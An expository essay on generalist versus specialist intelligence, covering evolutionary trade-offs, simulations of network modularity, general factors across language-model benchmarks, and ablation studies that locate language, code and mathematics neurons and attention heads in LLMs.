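Whether specialists do better than generalists depends on how much a generalist gives up at each task. Suppose a specialist collects 100 units of its own food and none of another. A generalist that collects 70 units of each gets 140 in total, more than either specialist, but one that collects only 30 of each gets 60, which is less. In mathematical models of a consumer with two foods and stable populations, evolution leads to one generalist or two specialists, depending on the curvature of this trade-off.

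The disadvantages of being a generalist have been difficult to measure. The biologists Futuyma and Moreno reviewed ecological specialisation in 1988, and decades later researchers still found little evidence that trade-offs explain why species have narrow niches. Even where adapting to one environment at first reduces success in another, later mutations sometimes restore that success, leaving a generalist with no apparent disadvantage.

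All organisms are nonetheless specialised to some extent. One possible reason is that a generalist meets each problem less often and so adapts to it more slowly. For a general mind, this delay would be less serious than an inherent trade-off between abilities, because more learning could make up for it. The analogy is loose, though, because a brain can learn one skill without changing all its others, whereas a beak can have only one shape at a time.

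### What general minds gain

Specialised mechanisms work well when the same problem recurs for many generations. In 2005 the psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald argued that general mechanisms are fallible but powerful tools for reaching evolutionary goals, such as getting food, in uncertain and novel surroundings. On their account, a general mechanism works with specialised ones, combining information from several of them to solve a problem that none of them evolved to handle. They argued that working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, is central to this process.

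A changing climate is one possible source of new problems, but it can't be the whole explanation. Flinn et al. (2005) object that many other species endured the same fluctuations without evolving anything like human intelligence. Competition with other people or animals may matter more, because an opponent can change its behaviour in response to any fixed strategy.

Satoshi Kanazawa, another evolutionary psychologist, claimed that general intelligence is itself an adaptation to novelty, which would make it one more specialised mechanism, with unfamiliar problems as its domain. But natural selection needs conditions that recur across generations, and a truly new problem has not occurred before. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, credits Cosmides and Tooby with identifying this paradox in 2002, and says that both Kanazawa and Chiappe and MacDonald avoid it. He proposes that general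 intelligence evolved in response to abstract relations that stay the same while the details change. For example, no two floods or fires are alike, but causes always come before their effects. The ability to reason about causes could therefore evolve in response to old problems and also help with new ones.

That is more convincing than treating novelty as a domain, which puts almost any unfamiliar problem into a single category. It also leaves open what people mean by general intelligence. An ability to reason about causes could be nearly universal in humans, so explaining how it evolved would not explain why people's scores on different tests correlate.

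In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a 2012 thread about AI on the online forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that specialised algorithms are generally far better than general ones, "for basic reasons of economics and computer science". In a related exchange, another participant asked why, if so, humans exist, since animals with more specialised intelligence should already have filled every niche that humans now occupy. The participant answered that a specialised algorithm may well outperform a general one once somebody has it, but that specialised ones are hard for both people and evolution to invent.

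Suppose that finding a specialised method takes 1,000 units of effort and the method saves one unit each time it works. The savings match the effort of the search only after 1,000 uses, so the search makes sense for a problem that comes up every day for three years but not for one that comes up twice in a lifetime. If there are many rare problems, a general method can be the better choice even though a specialised method would do better on each one. This is compatible with Cosmides and Tooby's account, which concerns problems that recurred for thousands of generations.

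Szabo thinks that choosing the right algorithm is itself a specialised skill, and that someone good at it in one domain may be bad at it in another. A reply in the *[LINK] Nick Szabo* thread cites the human economy as proof that a general-purpose system can match every existing specialised algorithm if it operates across enough domains. The example partly supports Szabo, because an economy gets much of its efficiency from the division of labour. But surgeons and lawyers do their specialised work with the same kind of brain. General learning may be valuable largely because it can produce specialists when they are needed.

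### General factors in animals

If general intelligence has evolutionary advantages, other animals may have it too. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) concludes that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with this possibility. But it warns that researchers still have to validate the inference from a statistical general factor to general intelligence, especially in primates. One of the 28 commentaries on the article denies that positive correlations between all tests are evidence of domain-general intelligence. For example, a bolder or healthier mouse might do better in every maze without being better at reasoning.

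In 2011 Reader, Hager and Laland compared primate species to look for a general factor. Such comparisons are even weaker evidence about how one animal's mind is organised. A species with a larger brain could have more of every ability even if those abilities were separate, just as the richest company in the earlier example had better programs that shared no code.

Burkart and colleagues also propose that modules can arise in two ways. Primary modules develop automatically and have fixed content, while secondary modules form when an animal learns a skill and practises it until it becomes automatic. They think the minds of humans and other vertebrates mix both kinds, in proportions that vary widely between species, and that young animals need social contact to build many of their skills. So an ability that is separate in an adult need not have evolved separately. For example, the three men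 with aphasia could divide numbers without grammar, but division is far too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it.

### Simulations of when separate parts evolve

Because researchers can't watch a brain evolve, they simulate evolution in small networks. A program generates random networks, scores each on a task, copies the better ones with random mutations, and repeats the scoring and copying. A network is modular if its units form clusters with many connections inside them and few between them.

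Networks that evolve towards a fixed goal usually don't become modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a network that starts with modules soon loses them, because so many connections between modules are possible that at least one almost always improves performance.

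Kashtan and Alon found in 2005 that modules could evolve in a network if its goal kept changing but the sub-problems stayed the same. One of their tasks used an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right, where certain patterns on each side counted as an object. The network might first have to report whether there were objects on both sides, and later whether there was an object on either side. Both goals involve the same two sub-problems, recognising an object on the left and recognising one on the right. A network with a module for each side can adapt by changing only how it combines their outputs, whereas a network that mixes the two sides may need rebuilding. In the experiments, networks evolved a module for each sub-problem, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules after each change of goal.

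In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) looked for this pattern in nature. They found that bacteria from changing environments tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions than bacteria from stable ones. This fits the theory, but a correlation with how much environments change doesn't show that they change by recombining the same sub-problems.

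In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. In a real brain, connections use material and energy, and long ones delay signals. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the same retina task. Each network had eight inputs, one output and up to 14 units in between, and had to judge all 256 possible patterns. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the number of correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks whose connections had a smaller total squared length, although this affected selection only a quarter of the time.

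They measured modularity with a score called *Q*, which is the share of a network's connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. A program divides the network into modules in the way that gives the highest *Q*. If 90% of connections fall inside two modules and chance would put 50% there, *Q* is 0.4.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
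| Median correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Adding a penalty for connections unexpectedly improved the networks' performance. Clune and colleagues suggest that this happened because the penalised networks had fewer connections to get right, and because a mutation in a modular network tends to affect only one part. Some networks performed perfectly with little modularity and high connection penalties, so selection for performance alone did not favour moving away from such designs. Among the perfect networks with lower penalties, modularity tended to rise as the penalty fell.

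The researchers moved only perfect networks to the new goal, so the faster adaptation wasn't due to a better starting score. To get 50 perfect networks for each of the two starting goals, they needed 110 and 116 runs with a connection cost, compared with 320 and 364 without one.

Several checks suggest that the connection cost caused the modularity. The researchers did not get the same effect when they gave selection a random number as its second objective, or when they made mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. The cost still raised *Q* to 0.35 when they shuffled the positions of the inputs, which mixed the left and right inputs together.

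The cost also increased modularity when networks had to decide whether any four of the eight pixels were black, a task that needs information from all eight. *Q* was still lower than on the ordinary retina task. Modular wiring therefore doesn't prove that a network's task has separate parts.

Changing goals and connection costs can produce more modularity together than either does alone. At their most effective, changing goals alone produced about as much modularity as connection costs alone, but slow changes had a weaker effect. Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change by recombining the same sub-problems, or whether they do so often enough to produce modularity. Connection costs are more widespread, at least in brains. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), networks with a connection cost also evolved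 modules arranged in a hierarchy, while networks without one did not, even on a hierarchical task.

Other simulations show that whether modularity evolves depends on how the model works. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produce modular networks when a mutation multiplies a connection's strength by a random number, but not when it adds one. Multiplication keeps weak connections weak, so links between modules can weaken and stay that way. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a model of hosts and parasites with alternating targets, greater modularity did not evolve under any combination of settings, or in a version where only half of the genes took part in the contest.

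Modules can also evolve without a constantly changing environment. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, argue that modules arise when a set of genes must produce a new pattern of activity while keeping its old ones. This separation stops the new pattern from disrupting the old ones, a problem that resembles catastrophic forgetting.

Together, these simulations suggest that networks don't become modular just because their task has separable parts. With selection for performance alone, none of Clune's 50 runs produced a network with the left and right inputs in different modules, even though each side could be judged independently. Something else, such as a penalty for connections or changing goals, had to make mixing the inputs a disadvantage.

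The simulations leave out much of what makes entanglement hard to predict in larger systems. Clune's retina networks had at most 129 adjustable numbers and did not learn during their lifetimes. Their two sub-problems also shared few requirements, whereas medicine and law both require reading. A shared part for reading might need fewer connections than two separate ones, so a penalty on connections could favour sharing over separation. *Q* measures how a network's connections are arranged and does not show which abilities the network would lose if part of it failed.

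Ordinary pretraining of a language model most resembles selection for performance alone. Developers often add a small penalty for large weights, but the penalty is no larger for a connection between medicine and law than for one within medicine. If the simulations carried over to language models, we would expect them to mix their domains. The simulations are weak evidence for this, though, because their networks had only 129 adjustable numbers and language models have billions.

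## How benchmark scores correlate across language models

Psychologists discovered the positive manifold, the tendency of test scores to correlate, by giving the same tests to many people. Researchers have since done this with language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They usually find a stronger general factor than psychologists find in people. But models differ in age, size and budget, and these differences could produce a general factor even if no two abilities shared any parts.

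### Extracting a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others, so they rescale every column to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns to get a correlation matrix. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this for 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

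Three of their tests serve as an example: GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark; WinoGrande, which asks which of two words completes a sentence; and a multiple-choice health test on subjects such as clinical knowledge and medical genetics.

| | GSM8K | WinoGrande | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.69 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads the models out most. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. With weights *a*, *b* and *c*, the variance of the sum is

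*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + 2(0.69*ab* + 0.75*ac* + 0.90*bc*)

The variance is largest, at 2.56, when the weights are 0.546, 0.586 and 0.599. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component, and its variance the first eigenvalue of the matrix. Searching again among sums uncorrelated with the first gives eigenvalues of 0.34 and 0.09. Apart from rounding, the three eigenvalues add up to 3, the total variance of three rescaled benchmarks. The first component accounts for 2.56/3, or 85%, of that total. Because its weights are all positive and nearly equal, it looks like a general factor.

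If the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1 and the first component would still account for 33% of the variance. In a small sample, chance pushes that share higher. Researchers check for this by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times and seeing how large the first eigenvalue becomes.

Factor analysis, the method behind most figures for human *g*, usually gives a lower share of variance than principal component analysis because it sets aside the part of each score specific to one test. If five tests all correlate at 0.4, a general factor accounts for 40% of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5, or 52%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

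### A stronger factor than in humans

Ilić and Gignac took their scores from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. Factor analysis gave a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in humans, and a smaller factor for tests of knowledge and reading.

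Test scores correlate more strongly across models than across people partly because the tests differ. People get tired and lose concentration, so their tests have to be short. Fatigue and short tests both add noise, which weakens correlations. Half of the models' tests had at least 300 questions, but even among the six with 52 or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure. The models' tests also covered a narrower range of abilities, with nothing on spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

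Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. A test of intelligence should contain problems that are new to the test-taker, but a model may have practised similar ones during training. A student who has worked through every past exam paper could likewise do well in all subjects because of practice. Krakauer says that Ilić and Gignac settled on achievement, but what they wrote is less definite.

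Krakauer's own study collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released at the end of 2025. More than half of the table was empty, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models never took the new ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GSM8K
- MATH, competition mathematics
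- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions

The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in these 19 models' scores. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Release date | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
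| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened as companies began to specialise, but he calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. The last period has only four models, too few for his shuffling test. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% or more about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four models. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence of anything, including a general factor.

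The drop before that is slightly better supported. On all five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Improvement over time could have contributed to this drop, although Krakauer argues that it can't explain it because models within a period are only a few months apart. The second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so improvement could have raised the correlations more in the second. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores differ less and noise accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

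### Date, size and shared training

Newer models are better at almost everything, so benchmarks will correlate in any sample that covers several years. In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI warns that such figures depend heavily on the range of models tested. One set of results in the comparison runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

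Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that scores above the trend for its release date in mathematics also tends to do so in programming and science.

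Size is another obvious explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, with the steepest gains below about ten billion parameters. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Two tests with their average loading of 0.81 should correlate at 0.81², or 0.66. If size affects scores only through the general factor, each test correlates with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44. Holding size constant then gives

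(0.66 − 0.44²) / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.57

The correlation therefore falls only from 0.66 to 0.57. The real effect of size is probably somewhat larger, because this calculation treats a curved relationship as a straight line.

Release date and model size do not explain the whole factor, but correcting for them does not remove the effect of spending. A company that spends more than its rivals on computing power and good training text can release a model of the same size in the same month that is better at everything. The three imaginary companies whose medical, legal and programming software shared no code were in this situation. Ilić and Gignac did not have enough information about training data or methods to correct for them.

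Overlap in training data could have a similar effect. Most developers train on large collections of web text, which cover medicine, law and programming together. If one company gets better at removing spam and duplicate pages, its model may improve in all three subjects without any of them helping the others. Many public models are also fine-tuned versions of the same few parent models and inherit their strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their original 3,862 models to reduce this problem, but they relied partly on comparing the models' names, which wouldn't catch every closely related model.

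Laboratories also know which benchmarks customers will look at, and a laboratory that prepares its model for one will usually prepare it for the others. Krakauer points out that this doesn't happen in human intelligence testing, where the test writers don't design the test takers.

The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. If a sample included many programs like this, and scored them zero on every task they couldn't attempt, the general factor would be much weaker. These studies leave such programs out because they can't take the tests. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, even if they are very capable in their own domain.

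### What remains after the general factor

If abilities compete for a fixed capacity, we might expect trade-offs between them once the general factor is removed. Krakauer removed the first component from his five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, abilities trade off against one another.

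But the method produces most of this result. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five rescaled scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average in mathematics has to be below it on some other benchmark, whether or not the abilities compete. If the remainders for the five benchmarks vary equally, their mean correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is almost the same as Krakauer's figure of −0.24.

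The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. After the general factor was removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer sees one group of benchmarks for difficult reasoning and another for carrying out routine steps. But these groups weren't very stable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. If the two abilities shared parts because of how language models work, the correlation should not almost disappear within a year, although samples of seven models could easily exaggerate the change.

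Epoch AI did a similar analysis with newer and more varied benchmarks, using only models that had at least eight scores and estimating missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance, far less than Krakauer's 90%. The second was on the border of statistical significance, and the others were no larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component were good at using computers and completing office tasks, but relatively poor at visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

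The general factor may reflect one "deep" ability, or it may be "contingent", the result of developers improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI says benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. It takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

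That is evidence that transfer between these abilities was limited, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. But two abilities can share parts even if training one doesn't improve the other. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task their developers did not train them for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

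### Uneven abilities

Models can do very well on difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. AI researchers call this jaggedness, and it might seem to conflict with a strong general factor. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it by comparing models with people. For each task *i*,

*zᵢ* = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

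The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values across tasks. Each *z* is limited to between −3 and 3 so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index. A model with the same *z* on every task scores zero, however far above or below people it is.

Their worked example, from researchers at Google DeepMind, compares two of Google's models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

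| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two scores, and Morris and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of the method. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The human mathematics scores come from entrants to a demanding competition. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise the index for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 2.0.

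Models can be jagged even if their scores share a perfect general factor. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 on visual puzzles. Every model is far better at mathematics, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. Calculating a correlation rescales each benchmark's scores, which removes the difference in average score between benchmarks. That difference is a large part of what people notice when they call models jagged.

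Some philosophers object to any single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and say that it is more general when it covers more goals and environments. To turn this into one number, somebody would have to list the kinds of task, weight them and combine the results. They argue that for any formula that did this, another equally plausible one would give a very different answer. For example, people are bad at calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but few would count this heavily against human general intelligence.

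The argument is convincing for comparisons between very different minds, such as a person and a language model. It is weaker within a group whose abilities correlate strongly, because the choice of weights then matters less. In the three-benchmark example, giving GSM8K three times the weight of each of the other two tests produces a score that correlates at 0.98 with a simple average. If the tests were uncorrelated, the correlation would be 0.87. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses much information only to the extent that correlations are weak.

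They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from one test. A high IQ score suggests that a person has other abilities because those abilities correlate among people. The same correlations may not hold among language models, so the same score may not mean the same thing for a model. One absurd mistake also doesn't show that a model lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it.

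A general factor describes a group, but it's also possible to measure how general a single system is. The method requires a scale of difficulty that applies to every task. Capability, Ψ, is the area under a graph of the share of tasks the system solves at each level of difficulty. If *H* is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, with each level weighted equally, its spread is

*S* = √(Ψ(2*H* − Ψ))

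and its generality is 1/*S*. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, so Ψ is 5, *H* is 2.5 and the spread is zero, which means perfect generality. Another solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do all the mathematics and none of the reading. It also has a capability of 5, but its *H* is 5 and its spread is 5, so its generality is only 0.2.

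In tests of predicting the next letter in a series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved many difficult series but failed at simple ones with other patterns. Their capability was high, but they were less general than most of the people who took the test. The measure can therefore detect a specialist without comparing it with a population. Its main weakness is the difficulty scale, since a task that is easy for a person may be hard for a machine.

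Perfect generality doesn't imply entanglement. A bundle of separate programs for medicine, law and programming would be perfectly general if each program solved every task in its subject up to level 5 and none above.

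## Switching off parts of a trained language model

Researchers can test whether two abilities use the same parts of a model by damaging those parts. Correlations between benchmarks can't show this. Researchers can damage a model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain, and they can undo the damage. Experiments so far suggest that languages and computer code separate easily inside a model, that academic subjects are much harder to separate, and that mathematics depends on some of the same neurons as code.

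### Four subjects and four languages

Armstrong and colleagues studied three small models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. Together, the models have 939,008 neurons in their feed-forward layers, which process each token after the attention mechanism has added information from the rest of the text. The researchers divided text into domains in two ways, by subject and by language. The subject domains were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science, all represented by exam questions written in English. The language domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

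The researchers first recorded each neuron's average activity in each domain. A neuron's domain share is its activity in one domain divided by its total activity in all four. For example, a neuron that averages 6 on Chinese, 2 on English, 1 on Spanish and 1 on code has a Chinese share of 6/10, or 60%. A neuron equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. To damage the model's ability in a domain, they silenced the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for it. From the resulting damage, they subtracted the damage caused by silencing the same number of random neurons.

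For subjects, no neuron in any model had a share above 60%, and 99% of neurons were below 39%. Silencing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy in that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and in the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. The target subject lost up to 2.4 times as much as the others, so the damage was weakly selective, although Armstrong and colleagues call the results flat. The neurons for elementary science were the least selective, and silencing them harmed all four subjects.

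The results for languages were very different:

| Model | Neurons with a share above 60% | Mean rise in loss, target domain | Mean rise in loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

When the loss rises by 1.82, the model typically gives the right token about a sixth of the probability it would otherwise have. The largest rise was 8.58, for Chinese in Mistral, which divides that probability by about 5,300. Mistral's loss on English rose by only 0.013. Silencing 2,293 neurons, 0.5% of Mistral's total, raised its loss on Chinese by 6.09.

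However, the method makes clean separation more likely, because ranking neurons by share selects those that other domains hardly use and leaves out those that several domains use heavily. The result therefore shows that each language depends on some neurons of its own, but each may also depend on many shared ones. Armstrong and colleagues also report that the sets of neurons for different languages barely overlap, which is almost inevitable because a neuron with a 60% share in Chinese can have at most a 40% share in Spanish. The sets for different subjects also overlapped by less than 2%, yet silencing one subject's set still harmed performance in the others.

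The experiment also tested languages and subjects differently. The researchers measured how well the model predicted ordinary text in each language, and how often it chose the right answer to multiple-choice exam questions in each subject. Damage to whatever a model uses to handle multiple-choice questions would lower its score in every subject.

A simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' internal activity more than 85% of the time. The combined activity of many neurons therefore contains information about the subject, even though no group of neurons serves that subject alone.

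### Why languages might separate more easily

Armstrong and colleagues think the explanation lies in the training data. Chinese text consists of characters that rarely appear in English, so training on it repeatedly adjusts parameters that training on English does not. Questions about biology and physics share their grammar and much of their academic vocabulary, so training on them adjusts mostly the same parameters. The researchers conclude that separate groups of neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level".

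This is plausible, but they didn't train any models on different data to test it. The damage to languages may also have a simpler cause. The neurons for Spanish and Chinese were concentrated in the models' final layers, which finalise the prediction of the next token, while those for English and code were spread more evenly. Silencing the Chinese neurons may mostly stop a model from producing Chinese words, without affecting the information it stores about the topics of Chinese text.

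Armstrong and colleagues' claim that larger models rely more on their specialised neurons is weaker. They infer it from damage to the target language, which increased from the smallest of the three models to the largest. But the models come from different companies and have different designs and training data. Even if size made no difference, three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

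Results from another method also show that languages divide a model more than subjects do. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to a general Qwen model and a version fine-tuned for mathematics, then identified the 1% of internal channels, or output values, that differed most between the two. English mathematics and English science shared 68% of these channels, and Arabic mathematics and Arabic science shared 81%. English and Arabic mathematics shared only 25%, and English and Arabic science 27%. These channels show where fine-tuning changed the model's activity, which may not be where the abilities reside.

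There may still be more subject-specific neurons than Armstrong's method could find. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by how much they contribute to a model's output, and selects the top 6.25% for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different domains and about 6% by chance. But multiple-choice and open-ended text of the same kind shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, so some apparent differences between subjects could be differences in format.

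The best evidence against the "only where" part of Armstrong's conclusion comes from Han and colleagues, who studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and looked for the neurons whose activity explained the difference. For each of 46 tasks, they replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons with activity from the other problem in the pair, then tested the model on the remaining tasks.

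| Neurons altered | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Physical and social reasoning problems are both written in ordinary language, so two kinds of problem can apparently rely on separate neurons without being written in different notations. The problems do use different words, since one kind mentions objects and the other mentions people. However, GPT-2, an older model that represents these words but can't solve the problems, did not show the same separation between the two kinds of reasoning.

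The two studies may be compatible, because one looked at kinds of reasoning and the other at academic subjects. Medicine requires reasoning about bodies, people and numbers, and law requires at least two of these, so the two subjects could share most of the neurons they need even if each kind of reasoning has its own. Comparing paired problems also misses some shared neurons. A neuron that is equally active in both versions, perhaps because it helps the model read the question, adds nothing to the difference between them and so doesn't appear on the list.

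It is easier to show that a model's performance on a subject depends on certain neurons than to show that those neurons are used only for that subject. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing the 1% of neurons most active on medical text cut medical performance by 20%, and silencing the top 5% cut it by 62.6%. But neurons that are very active on medical text may be very active on all text, which is why Armstrong and colleagues compared activity across domains.

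### Code neurons and mathematics

The tables for languages and code did not include mathematics, so Armstrong and colleagues tested it separately on 150 school-level word problems from GSM8K, with the same sets of neurons silenced.

| Neurons silenced | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
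| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Silencing the code neurons lowered scores by 17, 24 and 16 points more than silencing random neurons did. The problems are short stories in English, yet in every model, solving them depended more on the code neurons than on the English ones. A domain can therefore look almost perfectly separable in a damage table and still support an ability that the table leaves out.

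With 150 questions, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about five points, so the effect of the code neurons is probably real in all three models. Its size is less certain, because the researchers used only one random set of neurons per model. In Qwen, silencing that random set happened to raise the score, which makes the loss from silencing the code neurons look larger, although Armstrong and colleagues cite the same rise as a reason to call their Qwen figures conservative. Compared with the intact model, silencing the code neurons lowered Qwen's score by 12 points.

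Llama is a partial exception, since silencing its English neurons also lowered its score by 13 points, and silencing its Chinese neurons lowered it by 10. The researchers presume that Llama's Chinese training text contained more mathematics than that of the other models. But Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, has probably seen plenty of mathematics in Chinese too, and it lost only 1.3 points when they silenced its Chinese neurons.

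It is unclear why mathematics needs the code neurons. Code and worked solutions both contain numbers, symbols and explicit steps, so training could adjust the same parameters for both. The shared neurons might help a model to reason in steps, or just process digits and operators. The researchers did not silence neurons chosen for mathematics and then test code, so they tested the dependence in only one direction. Han's results make the link more credible. In much larger models, and using a different method, Han found that mathematics and code shared many more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning did.

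### Attention heads

The attention mechanism consists of many small units called heads. For each token, a head picks out relevant earlier tokens and passes on information from them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that serve particular abilities in six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads each.

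Testing every head separately is slow, so they silenced random groups of heads and measured the model's accuracy each time. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the silenced heads + error

with a penalty that pushes most of the estimated effects to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones the task seems to need. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, finding five heads for mathematics took 100 tests, compared with 5,120 for an exhaustive search that removes the worst head and starts again. The equation assumes that the effects of different heads add up, which is only roughly true.

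The researchers silenced the top five heads for each ability and compared the loss with the average loss on four general benchmarks.

| Ability | Points lost on the ability | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23 to 61 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Code | 7 to 49 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 22 to 80 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
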